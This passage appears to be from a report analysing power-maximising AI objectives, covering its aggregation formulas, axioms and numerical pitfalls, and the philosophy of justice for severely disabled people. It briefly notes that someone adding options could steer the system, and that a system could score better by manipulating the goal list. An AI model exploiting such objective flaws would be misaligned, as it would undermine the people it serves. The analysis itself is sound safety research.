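| Tiny Gain | 1.10 | Dan |
| Strip Everyone | 3.74 | Dan |

Ana's complaint is never more than 0.1. If nothing could raise her power, she would have no complaint under any option, and the rule would still distinguish between the options by their effects on the others. Methods that train machine-learning systems on their shortfall from the best achievable result work similarly.

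The weakness of this version is that an option the system rejects can still change its decision. Suppose the system can only help Ben or help Dan. The rule selects Help Ben, since Dan's complaint (0.58) is smaller than Ben's would be under Help Dan (0.73). Now add a third option that would give Dan 20 bits by taking away every choice Ben and Cleo have. The rule rejects that option, but because Dan could have had 20 bits, his complaint about Help Ben rises to 1.31 and the rule switches to Help Dan. Someone who could add options to the system's list could steer its decisions this way. Comparing the options two at a time avoids this problem but can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

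The three philosophers and economists disagree about how serious this is. Two of them think that an option that is permissible on a long list must stay permissible when other options are removed, and the third does not. Their search assumed that benefits can be fully measured and compared between people, so the difficulty would remain even if the system could measure everyone's power perfectly.

### How many children outweigh one disabled person?

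Over about 15 years, the economist Wulf Gaertner and his colleagues asked economics and business students about a version of Harsanyi's education case. In their version, a small society has a sum of money that can either help a disabled person or pay for an intelligent child's education. With help, the disabled person would learn some very basic things and would no longer depend totally on others in some areas of daily life. This gain is modest but not tiny. The disabled person is the worst-off whatever the society decides.

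*A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time* (Gaertner, 2011) reports the answers of 418 students at the University of Osnabrück in Germany, who chose between spending money on a disabled person and spending it on a child's education. The questionnaire then changed the case so that the same money could educate two children, then three, then four. Someone who gives the worst-off absolute priority should choose the disabled person every time.

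| Year | Students | First chose the disabled person | Later switched to the children | Never switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 65 | 92% | 20% | 72% |
| 1990 | 93 | 90% | 32% | 58% |
| 1993 | 81 | 88% | 38% | 49% |
| 2002 | 80 | 88% | 46% | 40% |
| 2003 | 99 | 86% | 52% | 32% |

In every year, a large majority put the disabled person ahead of a single child, but over time fewer students kept to that choice as the number of children grew. By 2003, about a quarter switched as soon as there was a second child. The fall in unconditional support remained significant after Gaertner allowed for differences in age, sex, job experience and family background. He suggests that worries about the underfunding of German education may have contributed, and several students commented that education makes a country richer.

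The decline was less steady than the table suggests. *Evaluation via Extended Orderings* (Gaertner and Jungeilges, 1999) also reports two groups from 1994, which the later analysis left out because it lacked their personal details. In those groups, 62% and 60% never switched, about the same as in 1990. At the time, Gaertner and Jungeilges thought the Osnabrück students' judgements were stable, with 1993 as an unexplained exception.

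Gaertner and Jungeilges also gave the questionnaire to 67 students in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1997–98. About 66% first chose the disabled person, 52% later switched to the children, and only 3% chose the disabled person every time. Gaertner and Jungeilges suggest that the lack of concern for disabled people in the Soviet period may explain the difference. But the questionnaire was in English, and these students more often gave sequences of answers that were hard to interpret, so some may have misunderstood it.

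Another case put to the students set severe needs against a luxury, fine wine. In the Osnabrück groups of 1989 and 1990, between 96% and 100% of students refused to favour the wine lovers, however many groups of them stood to gain. This fits Scanlon's judgement about the World Cup, and it suggests that in the education case the students weighed the importance of schooling as well as the number of children.

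If an AI objective is meant to reflect what people want, these results count against giving the worst-off absolute priority, at least among these students. By 2003, two-thirds of them would not give a disabled person absolute priority, even when the gain was a real increase in independence and at most four children had competing claims. The questionnaire varied only the number of children, so the surveys do not show how small a gain, or how large a loss to others, would have changed the minds of the remaining third.

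## What happens under a smooth formula that favours people with less power

A soft aggregate gives people with less power extra but finite weight, much as many of Gaertner's students did when they put a disabled person ahead of one child but not ahead of several. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power at a given moment with the formula

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

where *I* is one person's power in bits and the sum runs over all people. Each person adds a term that measures how little power they have. With ξ = 1, someone with 0 bits adds 1, someone with 1 bit adds 1/2, and someone with 10 bits adds 1/1,024. A smaller total is better, and the minus sign and logarithm turn it into a score in bits, where higher is better.

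The table gives the scores for the four-person example at ξ = 1, with Ana in the sum and without her.

| Option | Total of the terms | *P* | *P* without Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Ben | 1.142 | −0.19 | 2.82 |
| Help Dan | 1.516 | −0.600 | 0.955 |
| Keep | 1.517 | −0.601 | 0.953 |
| Tiny Gain | 1.626 | −0.70 | 0.66 |
| Strip Everyone | 4 | −2 | −1.58 |

This ranking is sensible. Help Ben ranks first by a wide margin, Dan's 4 extra bits barely matter, and Tiny Gain ranks below leaving everyone alone. The formula is also separable, so Ana adds exactly 1 to the total under every option that leaves her at zero. This lowers all of those scores without changing their order.

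### The axioms behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from nine axioms. The first five require that *P* depends only on individual people's power, that it doesn't matter which person has which level of power, that *P* is continuous and rises whenever anyone's power rises, that the ranking is separable, and that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. Together these imply that the objective is built from a sum with one term per person, and that each term approaches zero as that person's power grows without limit.

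The next axiom, delay invariance, requires that the ranking not change when everyone loses the same number of bits, as happens when a delay makes every goal less attainable by the same factor. The terms must then follow a straight line, a rising exponential or a falling exponential. Adding either of two further axioms leaves only the falling exponential. Under the first, moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, provided the recipient doesn't end up the more powerful of the two. Under the second, one person can suffer losses that no gain to someone who started out equally powerful would make up for. The last axiom requires the scores of independent situations to add up when there is only one person, which produces the logarithm.

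The argument has a gap at the floor group's level of power. Under the coverage axiom, at least one goal is already attained at every moment and has a *C* of 1, which no delay can discount. Two situations can therefore never differ in the way that delay invariance describes, so delay invariance rules nothing out. The published proof avoids this by allowing negative scores. The exponential is still a reasonable choice, but a designer who adopts coverage doesn't have to use it, and could pick a curve that is flatter near 0 bits and gives Ana's smallest gains less weight.

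### How far the formula protects a last bit

Corollary 4.1 in the 2026 paper shows how strongly ξ protects a person's last choice. If *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to *k* other people who start at 1 bit each can make up for taking one person from 1 bit to 0. Before the change, the *k* + 1 people together add at most 1 to the total. Afterwards, the person at 0 alone adds 1 and the others still add a positive amount, so the total has gone up.

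With ξ = 1, this protects Ben against one other person. With ξ = 2 it protects him against three, and with ξ = 10 against 1,023. Gains count for less when they go to people who start with more power, so it takes more of these people to outweigh Ben's loss. At ξ = 1, Ben's last bit counts for 0.5 in the total and another person's move from 10 bits to 11 counts for only 1/2,048, so it would take more than 1,024 such people to outweigh Ben.

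Heitzig and Potham concede that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But a system that serves millions of people will often find 1,025 who could each gain a bit. At any finite ξ, the formula gives great weight to Ben's last choice, which is weaker protection than a right to it. The corollary also doesn't protect Ana, who has no last bit to lose. If the system could raise her from 0 to anything above 1 bit by taking Ben's only bit, the result would score higher under the formula.

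Tiny Gain fails at ξ = 1 mainly because of Cleo's loss. Ana's gain of a hundredth of a bit lowers the total by 0.0069, while Cleo's loss raises it by 0.109 and Dan's raises it by only 0.0068. If the equipment had taken 3 bits from Dan and none from Cleo, the formula would have ranked Tiny Gain just above Keep. Real people may have closer to 20 bits, and about 7,200 people with that much power could each lose half of the outcomes open to them before their losses outweighed Ana's gain.

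Raising ξ makes this worse. Tiny Gain overtakes Keep and Help Dan at about ξ = 2.05 and Help Ben at about ξ = 4.9, so a designer who raises ξ to protect Ben's last bit against more people soon gets the same answer as leximin. False gains for the people with the least power also count heavily. Freezing a passive person's surroundings, which raised that person's score from 1.0 to 4.1 in an earlier example, would take 0.44 off the total at ξ = 1, more than Ben's two extra bits do.

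Suppose, though, that nothing can change Ana's score, whether correctly or by mistake. Separability then means she can't affect how the options rank in a single choice, but she can still affect what the system does in at least three ways. All three follow from the published equations, but neither paper describes them, and the numbers below are this report's own calculations.

### A weaker preference for helping everyone else

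Heitzig and Potham's system chooses partly at random, and a number β sets how strongly it favours better options. They deliberately keep β finite, because a system that always chose the highest-scoring option would also exploit errors in its model and omissions from the measure.

In the simplest case, each action leads straight to a final state and two further parameters, η and ρ, equal 1. The probability of choosing an action is then proportional to the total of its terms, with that total raised to the power −β. The relative probability of two actions therefore depends on the ratio of their totals, and a person with zero power adds 1 to both totals.

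Suppose that β = 10 and ξ = 1, and that the system can either raise one person from 5 bits to 6 or do nothing. If that person is alone, the total is 1/64 if the system helps and 1/32 if it does nothing, so it favours helping by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Adding a second person who stays at zero bits raises the totals to 65/64 and 66/64. The odds fall to (66/65)¹⁰, or about 1.16 to 1, and the system helps only about 54% of the time, even though the help and the person receiving it are the same.

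The four-person example shows the same thing on a larger scale. The odds of Help Ben against Keep are about 418,000 to 1 without Ana and 17 to 1 with her. Suppose we leave out Tiny Gain and replace Ana with 16 babies at 0 bits, about as many as live in a town of a thousand. The system then picks Strip Everyone about 7% of the time, compared with about once in 300,000 choices with Ana alone. Stripping a whole town would add far more to the total, and the odds against it would stay enormous. The danger is in choices that affect only a few people, which are most of the choices an assistant makes.

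Raising β would restore the preference, but returning to 1,024 to 1 with one person at zero would take a β of about 454, and β would have to rise in proportion to the number of people at zero. Raising it would also remove much of the caution β was meant to provide, because the system would respond more sharply to its own mistakes. At β = 454, an error of a hundredth of a bit in Ana's estimated power produces odds of about 21 to 1 in favour of an option that does nothing for her, compared with 1.07 to 1 at β = 10.

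In the supplement to the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham propose a different selection rule to limit approximation errors, and it happens to avoid the problem. The rule divides the options' values by the gap between the best and the worst before comparing them. If η = 1, anything Ana adds to every option cancels out. But the odds between the best and worst options are always the same (about 22,000 to 1 at β = 10), even when their values differ by less than the system can measure. The rule also makes preferences depend on how bad the worst option is. If Help Ben, Help Dan and Keep are the only options, the odds of Help Ben against Keep are about 22,000 to 1. Adding Strip Everyone lowers those odds to about 3.7 to 1.

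### Terms too small for the computer to register

Someone who wanted to protect Ben's last bit against a thousand other people would set ξ to about 10. A person at 0 bits then still adds 1 to the total, but a person with 6 bits adds 2⁻⁶⁰, roughly a billionth of a billionth.

Most scientific software stores numbers in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits. When a program adds a number of 2⁻⁵³ or less to 1, the result is exactly 1. At ξ = 10, adding anyone above about 5.3 bits therefore doesn't change a sum that already contains one person at zero. Cleo and Dan are both above that level, so Keep and Help Dan get identical scores. An option that cut Cleo and Dan to 5.3 bits each would get the same score.

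With a thousand people at zero, the cutoff falls to about 4.4 bits. Neural networks often run in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits and lowers the cutoff to about 2.4 bits with only one person at zero. At ξ = 1, the cutoff with one person at zero is 53 bits in double precision and 24 bits in single precision.

This matters little for a softened system at β = 10, because a difference in the eighteenth decimal place would hardly have affected the odds even with exact arithmetic. It matters more for a system that always takes the highest score. With exact arithmetic, that system would prefer Help Dan to Keep, and would leave Cleo and Dan alone. The program can avoid most of the damage by first subtracting each person's term under one option from their term under the other, and then adding up the differences. Ana's difference is exactly 0, so her term no longer causes other people's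 differences to be rounded away. Adding the smallest terms first also helps if there are very many of them.

### Moments that count for more because more people are at zero

The long-term objective adds up moments as well as people. For each moment, the system totals the terms, raises the total to the power η, and discounts the result by how far away the moment is. With η = 1, reducing the total by a given amount is worth the same at any moment, apart from the discount. With η above 1, the same reduction is worth more at moments when the total is already high, and having a floor group makes the total high.

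Suppose η = 2, discounting is negligible, and a system can help Ben on only one of two days. It could raise his power from 1 bit to 3 on Monday, or from 1 bit to 2 on Tuesday. The table gives the sum of the two squared totals, where lower is better.

| People at zero, whatever the system does | Help Ben on Monday | Help Ben on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| None on either day | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| One on Monday, three on Tuesday | 13.5 | 12.8 |

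With nobody at zero, the system gives Ben the larger benefit on Monday. With two more births on Tuesday, it chooses the smaller benefit, even though the choice doesn't affect the babies. The objective is therefore separable within a moment but not across moments, and here the floor group changes the ranking as well as the strength of the preference. The parameter ρ has the same effect on uncertain futures. When it is above 1, it gives more weight to the futures in which more people are at zero.

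The effect is small at η = 1.1, the value Heitzig and Potham used in their 2025 experiments. Tuesday gets only about 9% more weight than Monday, and the system still helps Ben on Monday. Setting η and ρ to exactly 1 removes the effect. The 2026 axioms allow this because they require only that both be above 0.

However, Heitzig and Potham required η to be above 1 in their 2025 paper so that the system would prefer steadier histories. Suppose that in one history, two people both have 1 bit on the first day and 2 bits on the second. In another, they take turns, so that each day one has 1 bit and the other has 2. The second history is steadier, but at η = 1 the two tie. Losing that preference seems a small loss compared with letting the number of births on a given day decide when Ben gets help.

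### Scores with no lower limit

In all of these examples, a person at the bottom adds 1 to the total. In the 2025 version, they could add much more, because their term is *X*^(−ξ), where *X* is the sum over their goals and can fall below 1. A coma patient with an *X* of 1 still adds 1, but the term grows without limit as *X* approaches 0.

If *X* is 0, the term is infinite. If *X* is 0 under every option, every option scores minus infinity and the objective gives no basis for choosing between them, just as with maximin. Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every course of events fulfil at least one goal rules out 0 but not very small values.

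They also suggest adding a small constant, ε, to *X* before taking the power. With ε = 0.01, nobody can add more than 100 at ξ = 1. They add it to keep their calculations stable, because a system that looks only a limited number of steps ahead makes errors, and their bound on those errors grows without limit as ε shrinks. A larger ε lowers this bound, and they consider setting ε to 1, in which case nobody could add more than 1.

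But ε = 1 weakens the protection of the last bit. At ξ = 1, a coma patient would add 1/2 to the total and a person with 1 bit would add 1/3, so taking someone's last bit would add only 1/6. Raising one other person from 1 bit to a very high level would subtract almost 1/3. Restoring the protection requires ξ to be at least 1.71. With the constant, delay invariance also holds only approximately, and only when *X* is much larger than 1. Heitzig and Potham expect that to be typical in the real world, and it is true of most people, but not of the floor group. The preference also remains weakened. With ε = 1, ξ = 1.71 and β = 10, the odds of raising someone from 5 bits to 6 while a coma patient is present are only about 1.06 to 1.

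The coverage axiom of the 2026 paper is a cleaner solution, because it stops *X* from falling below 1, but the programme does not always use it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) drops the axiom, so a person who can attain no goal scores minus infinity. This does no harm there, because the paper studies a single person and uses the score only in a bound that can't fall below zero. Putting that version of the measure into the formula for several people would bring back the infinite term.

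### What has been tested, and who is in the sum

Only one experiment in these papers trained a system to raise a human's power, and it was small. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a grid where a locked door separated a simulated human from most of the places the human might want to go. The robot was never told where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The result shows that the individual measure can produce useful help. But the experiment provides no evidence about a floor group, because there was only one human and so the sum over people had a single term.

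Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating the measures at scale and testing them empirically, but it does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. They also call for thorough, independent red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the whole approach fail. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself. They mention a separate manuscript on how a system could score better by manipulating the list of possible goals.

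The 2026 paper says little about whom the sum should include, only that problems with population ethics and with identifying "who counts as human" are likely to arise in very large settings. The answer matters a great deal for a floor group. All three effects would vanish if the designer left people at zero out of the sum, and an engineer who noticed the odds falling from 1,024:1 to 1.16:1 might be tempted to exclude them. The system would then have no reason to look for a device that could help Ana.

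Including only living people is no better, because Ana's death would cut the total under Keep from 1.52 to 0.52, a bigger improvement than Help Ben. The designer could prevent this by keeping everyone in the sum at 0 bits after death, so that her death changes nothing. But in a city with 20 deaths a day, the dead would add 7,300 to the total within a year, and at β = 10 the odds of raising someone from 5 bits to 6 would then be 1.00002 to 1.

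## What people at the floor are owed: the debate on capabilities and severe disability

An engineer who leaves people whose power is zero out of the sum makes much the same decision about power as Rawls made about justice. Rawls assumed that every citizen's strength and intelligence lie within a normal range, and that everyone is a "fully cooperating" member of society "over a complete life". He set aside people whose disabilities are too severe for that, and people with unusual and costly medical needs. He called their care "a pressing practical question", but left it to legislators to settle later, when they knew how common such conditions were and what treatment would cost.

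In *Beyond the Social Contract*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2003) argues that postponing the question of severe disability does lasting damage. Social contract theories imagine people of roughly equal ability making a deal from which everyone gains. Someone who needs a lot of help and can contribute little is a poor partner in such a deal. The contract theorist David Gauthier wrote that people with unusual disabilities are "not party to the moral relationships" that his theory supports. Rawls's version is fairer because the people making the agreement do not know their class, race or talents, but they do know that their abilities are within the normal range. By the time legislators consider people outside that range, the society has already chosen its principles of justice and its list of primary goods.

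The philosopher Eva Kittay made a related criticism of Rawls, drawing on her experience as the mother of Sesha, a woman with cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability. Sesha will never walk, talk or read. She loves music and pretty dresses, and she hugs her parents. In Nussbaum's summary, Kittay argues that Rawls left out dependency at five points in his theory. For example, his list of primary goods omits care, and his idea of cooperation between equals does not fit an adult looking after an infant or a parent with dementia. He also described free citizens as people who make valid claims on their own behalf, which leaves out any freedom that a dependent person might enjoy.

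Everyone begins life in this condition, and many people return to it, so the cases the theory leaves out include part of nearly every life. Rawls's best reply is that a theory has to start somewhere, and that if it works for the central case, others can extend it. That is reasonable as long as the extension leaves the starting point intact. Kittay's examples suggest that it would not, since care would have to be on the list of goods from the beginning. A designer who first perfects a measure of power for people who can choose, and plans to add the others later, will have the same problem, because by then the measure will detect only choice.

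### One threshold for everyone

Nussbaum's alternative, which she set out most fully in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), starts from what people need for a life with dignity. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, emotional attachments, play, practical reason and control over one's surroundings. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, and a functioning is actually doing or being it, so a person who is fasting has the capability to eat well without the functioning. She holds that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold level of each capability. Stark (2009) explains in *Respecting Human Dignity* that one person's shortfall in a capability cannot be offset by plenty of another capability or by a high average across society.

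In *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2008) gives two reasons for applying the same list of capabilities and the same threshold to everybody, including people with severe cognitive impairments. Giving only some citizens the right to vote or own property would fail to respect citizens as equals. A lower standard for disabled people would also weaken the incentive to help them reach the ordinary one. She points out that societies have often wrongly declared women, minorities and disabled people incapable of reasoning or choosing, so in practice it is best to proceed as though everyone could develop all the main capabilities.

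Nussbaum does set one condition. Full and equal human dignity belongs to any child of human parents who has at least one of an open-ended range of basic capacities, such as a capacity for love. In her view, a person in a persistent vegetative state does not meet this condition, and neither does a baby born without most of its brain, because there seems to be "no striving there". This condition could exclude Ana, and it would be risky for an AI system to apply, given how many patients diagnosed as vegetative have turned out to be able to follow commands.

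### When the threshold is out of reach

Many people above that line will never exercise practical reason at the threshold level, whatever support they get. *Úvahy o niektorých námietkach voči Nussbaumovej teórii spôsobilostí* (Foltin 2023), a Slovak article on objections to Nussbaum's theory, discusses this problem and four others. The same problem arises when power is measured in bits. Suppose justice requires everyone to have at least 2 bits. None of the five options in the four-person example achieves this, because Ana never has more than 0.01. An objective that scores options only by whether everyone has reached the threshold therefore gives all five the same score, including Strip Everyone.

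Counting the people above the threshold solves that problem. Help Ben then scores 3; Keep, Help Dan and Tiny Gain each score 2; and Strip Everyone scores 0. But Ana no longer affects the choice, and Tiny Gain ties with Keep even though Cleo and Dan each lose 3 bits under Tiny Gain. If the designer instead takes literally Nussbaum's call for "tireless efforts" to bring each person up to the threshold, the system has no point at which to stop spending on Ana. Foltin reports that other critics make a related complaint, that the theory gives no guidance on how to compromise when there is too little money for everyone.

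Nussbaum answers that people who cannot reach the threshold despite society's best efforts still have the capabilities on the list, but exercise some of them through a guardian. The ethicist Hojjat Soofi rejects this for people with dementia. He finds it implausible that a guardian can make up for a lost ability such as practical reasoning, according to *Dignity and exclusion* (Matthews 2022), a commentary on his work. He keeps Nussbaum's idea of dignity but supplements her account of flourishing with an existing list of signs of well-being in people with dementia.

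This brings the standard closer to what many patients can achieve. But it is open to the same objection, because someone in the last stage of dementia might have none of the capabilities on the new list. Soofi replies that there is too little evidence that anyone loses all of them, and that his account would remain rigorous even if some people did.

The first half of that reply is a good reason to keep looking for abilities that a patient may still have, but it helps less in designing an objective for a whole population. A rule that requires everyone to reach the threshold will fail if even one patient in a city has lost everything on the list.

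### Who has to agree

Stark thinks Nussbaum gives up too much by abandoning the social contract. A state that forces people to obey its laws owes reasons to everyone capable of acting on reasons, and a contract identifies principles that those people would have reason to accept. Nussbaum bases her list of capabilities on intuitions about dignity, which she checked in discussions with people from many cultures. Stark doubts that this is enough to justify using force.

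Nussbaum answers that people with very different religions and philosophies could all come to endorse the list. Stark responds that the people whose agreement counts in such a consensus must be "reasonable" in a demanding sense, which again excludes those with severe cognitive impairments. Others could perhaps agree on their behalf, but Nussbaum had already rejected that arrangement for the social contract, because the interests of people who cannot reason would then count only if others happened to care about them. Stark concludes that Nussbaum's theory is no more inclusive than the one it was supposed to replace.

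In a 2007 article, Stark suggested a way to repair Rawls's social contract. When choosing the basic principles, the parties would keep Rawls's assumption that everyone can cooperate fully, but they would drop it when setting the minimum that society guarantees to each person. Knowing that they might be unable to cooperate, they would choose a minimum that covered severe disability.

The best reply on Nussbaum's behalf distinguishes the people who choose the principles from the people the principles protect. She bases her list of capabilities on needs, so a person's entitlements do not depend on whether others are willing to include that person. She appeals to agreement only afterwards, to show that a divided society could accept the list. Stark can fairly answthat the people who must obey the principles still have not been given a justification for them, but that objection is made on behalf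 of people who can reason, and it does not show that the list is unfair to people who cannot.

Designers will face a version of this problem when they test an objective by asking people whether they approve of it, because nobody in the floor group can answer. Gaertner's students also decided what a disabled person in a story should get without that person having a say. High approval would show that an objective is acceptable to people with power, but the designer would need another way to check how it treats people without any.

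### Is someone who never had the potential for more badly off?

All of these writers assume that people with the most severe impairments have a claim of justice to extra help, but McMahan (1996) denies it in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*. He writes about a small group of people who from birth have lacked self-consciousness and have been almost entirely unresponsive to their surroundings and to other people. He considers whether justice requires society to compensate them because they are badly off, or because they are worse off than most people.

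McMahan distinguishes having a low level of well-being from being badly off. A contented dog has far less well-being than most human adults because it cannot enjoy music, deep friendship or learning, but we don't consider it unfortunate. We seem to judge how well a life is going against some standard, and the obvious one is what is normal for the species. By that standard, the dog is doing well, while a severely impaired person is doing very badly.

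McMahan thinks it is a mistake to judge how fortunate an individual is by what is normal for its species. He imagines that scientists give some chimpanzees the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child, and that these chimpanzees breed until they outnumber the ordinary ones. The normal level for the species would then rise, and the standard would imply that ordinary chimpanzees had become unfortunate even though their own lives had not changed, which he calls absurd.

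He prefers to compare a life with the best life that the individual's own native potential would have allowed. On this view, the philosopher Bertrand Russell would have been terribly unfortunate if a stroke had reduced him to the mental level of a contented dog, but a person born at that level and well cared for would not be.

| Individual | Badly off compared with the species? | Badly off compared with native potential? |
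|---|---|---|
| Adult after a devastating stroke | Yes | Yes |
| Healthy newborn | Yes, unless the standard varies with age | No, because the chance to develop is still to come |
| Person born with a very severe impairment and well cared for | Yes | No |
| Contented dog | No | No |

The three people in the table could all have close to 0 bits, so a measure of momentary power does not distinguish between them. McMahan's standard does, and his argument does not apply to most of the floor group. Ana once had the potential for far more than she has now, and so did most dying people. Under a rule based on complaints against the available options, Ana has no complaint if nothing can help her. By McMahan's standard she is still badly off, because he looks at what she could once have had.

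McMahan admits that he cannot answer every objection. If two infants will never develop further, one because of brain damage after birth and the other because it never had the potential, it seems arbitrary to call only the first unfortunate. He also cannot say exactly what counts as native potential. If surgeons learned to add the missing brain tissue, it is unclear whether the second infant would have had the potential all along. New devices change who belongs to the floor group in much the same way.

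The second reason is that severely impaired people are worse off than others. McMahan points out that animals are also worse off than most people, yet few think justice requires us to close that gap. He argues that if animals fall outside the scope of justice because they lack certain mental capacities, so do humans who lack the same capacities. It follows, he says, that if people must have these capacities before justice applies to them, justice can't require anyone to provide the capacities to those who lack them. Similarly, a power objective that left out people with zero power would give an AI no reason to raise them above zero.

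Kittay sees no reason to assume that anyone fits McMahan's descriptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*. McMahan has countered that some people probably do, because a brain can stop developing at any stage, including before the relevant capacities appear. The encyclopedia entry says that even if he is right, there is "daunting uncertainty" in judging that any particular person does. For an AI system, that uncertainty may matter more than who is right in the philosophical argument, because the system would have to apply the category to individuals.

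Nussbaum objects to the comparison with animals. She argues that a child with a profound intellectual disability cannot live happily with chimpanzees. The child will spend her whole life among human beings, in a society built around human abilities, so it makes sense to use a human standard for what she should have. McMahan accepts part of this. He says that dependence on others exposes such people to neglect, and that it stops being a misfortune only if their carers meet their needs.

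McMahan also thinks that people outside the scope of justice still have moral claims. Ordinary beneficence requires us to take their interests into account. Their parents and siblings have special reasons to protect them, and everyone else should respect those commitments. So even the position in this debate least favourable to people at the floor gives a system reasons to care what happens to them. McMahan and Nussbaum disagree about how strong these reasons are and where they come from.

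### Opportunities, control and actual care

*Capabilities for All?* (Begon 2017) proposes a change to Nussbaum's theory that brings it close to a measure of power. Nussbaum treats capabilities as opportunities for particular valuable functionings, such as using one's senses or forming emotional attachments. Begon objects that this insults people who live well without one of these functionings. Many autistic people, for example, want others to understand them and do not want a cure. If the state offers them treatment because it believes a dignified life requires the missing functioning, it ranks their lives below other people's, even if they can refuse.

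Begon would define capabilities as opportunities to control central areas of life. A deaf person would then be entitled to control over their sensory experience and education. That might equally mean a cochlear implant, or an interpreter and teaching in sign language.

This supports measuring power in bits in one respect: an outcome does not have to be normal or healthy to count. But Begon rejects simply maximizing people's options. In her view, people have a claim to control over particular areas of their lives. A single total in bits could hide a loss of control in one area behind gains in another. A care home resident who lost all say over who washes her, but gained a thousand television channels, might score higher than before. A designer who agrees with Begon should measure control over the body, the home and relationships separately.

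Begon expects her approach to include almost everyone, because few impairments leave a person with only one option in any area. This holds for the autistic, asexual, deaf and blind people she discusses, but not for people at the floor, whom she does not consider. Against Nussbaum, she asks why justice should require an opportunity for something that a person cannot achieve. The same objection applies to her own proposal, because someone who can't choose at all cannot achieve control.

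For such people, there is a strong case for looking at functionings. A full bottle on the table gives a newborn no opportunity to eat unless somebody does the feeding. Likewise, a patient who cannot ask for warmth, clean skin or pain relief needs others to provide them. When other people make every decision for someone, the only way to tell whether that person has benefited is to look at their actual condition. Begon lists several critics, including Cohen and Fleurbaey, who thought Nussbaum's view of a flourishing life should have led her to focus on functionings anyway.

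Nussbaum already allows exceptions. She supports compulsory schooling because children need it to develop adult capabilities. She also thinks a government should never humiliate its citizens, even if it first gave each of them ten cents and offered to sell them respect for that price. For adults in general, however, she insists on capabilities, because a government that required particular functionings would impose one view of the good life. She writes that good health without any opportunity for choice about it is "not worthy of one's human dignity".

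That remark is harsh when applied to Ana, because it implies that even the best nursing would leave her below the standard and that nobody could do anything more. Nussbaum's worry about imposing one view of the good life also has little force when a person has no view of her own to override.

The better argument for keeping capabilities is that carers may stop offering choices too soon. Someone who can't decide about surgery may still be able to decide which jumper to wear. A designer can address this by using functionings only in the areas where a person cannot choose, and by continuing to check whether the person has become able to choose there.

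### What a measure of control leaves out

A score in bits doesn't measure comfort, company or freedom from pain, so a system that follows only the score would give no weight to whether Ana is in pain. It could even favor reducing her care, because care takes up the time of people whose power does count.

Suppose that Cleo looks after Ana in the afternoons, washing her, turning her to prevent bedsores and sitting with her. If the system released Cleo from this duty and sent nobody in her place, Cleo would have 7 bits of power instead of 6. Assume that Ana would survive and would have 0 bits either way. Everyone's power, from lowest to highest, would then be 0, 1, 7 and 10 instead of 0, 1, 6 and 10. Leximin and the soft aggregate both rank this as an improvement, so they give the system a reason to end Ana's care. Maximin ranks the two outcomes equally, so it gives the system no reason to continue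 her care.

The objective is right to count the burden that caring places on Cleo. Nussbaum and Kittay both treat the burden on carers as a problem of justice in its own right, since most carers are women, and many work for low pay or none. The objective's mistake is to leave out the good that the care does. If the system had a separate reason to keep Ana comfortable, it could relieve Cleo by finding someone to share the work.

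The strength of Ana's claim to comfort depends on facts that the measure of power leaves out, such as whether she can feel anything. An unconscious patient and a newborn both have close to 0 bits of power, but the patient may not experience pain or company, while the newborn certainly feels cold. A designer therefore cannot infer a person's claims from their power, and a system should never record a score of zero as meaning that there is nothing more to do for that person.

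### Can a guardian's power count as the person's own?

If guardians could exercise a person's capabilities for them, much of this difficulty would disappear. Ana might have 0 bits of power alone but 6 with a guardian who could choose among 64 outcomes on her behalf.

Nussbaum wants guardians to help people decide, wherever possible, rather than decide for them. For example, if a young woman with a profound intellectual disability cannot vote alone, her guardian should consult her and try to vote in line with her preferences. If nobody can find out what these are, the guardian should vote on her behalf as best they can. *Equality, Freedom, and/or Justice for All* (2009), a response to Nussbaum, notes that this emphasis on guardianship is a challenge for disability studies, which has tended to stress disabled people representing themselves.

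International law has moved toward helping disabled people make their own decisions. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them the support they need to exercise it. Safeguards must protect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and prevent conflicts of interest and undue influence. In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must replace systems in which one person decides for another. If supporters can't establish what someone wants after significant efforts, they should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their own view of the person's best interests. Some governments disagree. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, for example, they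 declared that they understood it to allow one person to decide for another in some circumstances.

The difference between supporting a person's decision and substituting for it is whether the decision would have changed if the person had wanted something else, and this can be measured in bits. Suppose a man could live in either of two houses and is equally likely to prefer either. If his supporter always identifies his preference and acts on it, he has 1 bit of power over where he lives, even though someone else signs the papers. If the supporter is right 80% of the time, he has about 0.28 bits. If a guardian picks the house nearest the hospital regardless of what the man wants, the man has 0 bits and the guardian holds the power.

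By this test, Sesha probably has some power through her parents if they play more of the music that makes her sway. A newborn has some too when a parent can tell a hungry cry from a cold one, because the baby's need then determines whether a bottle or a blanket arrives. The designer has to decide whether a need counts as a choice, but attentive carers can take some people out of the floor group without any new technology.

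Crediting people with everything their guardians could do would be a serious mistake. Appointing a guardian for Ana would then appear to raise her from 0 bits to 6. Under maximin or leximin, the system would therefore have a reason to appoint guardians for everyone near the floor, and some of them would lose choices they could have made with support. The calculation would also count the guardian's options twice, once for the guardian and once for Ana.

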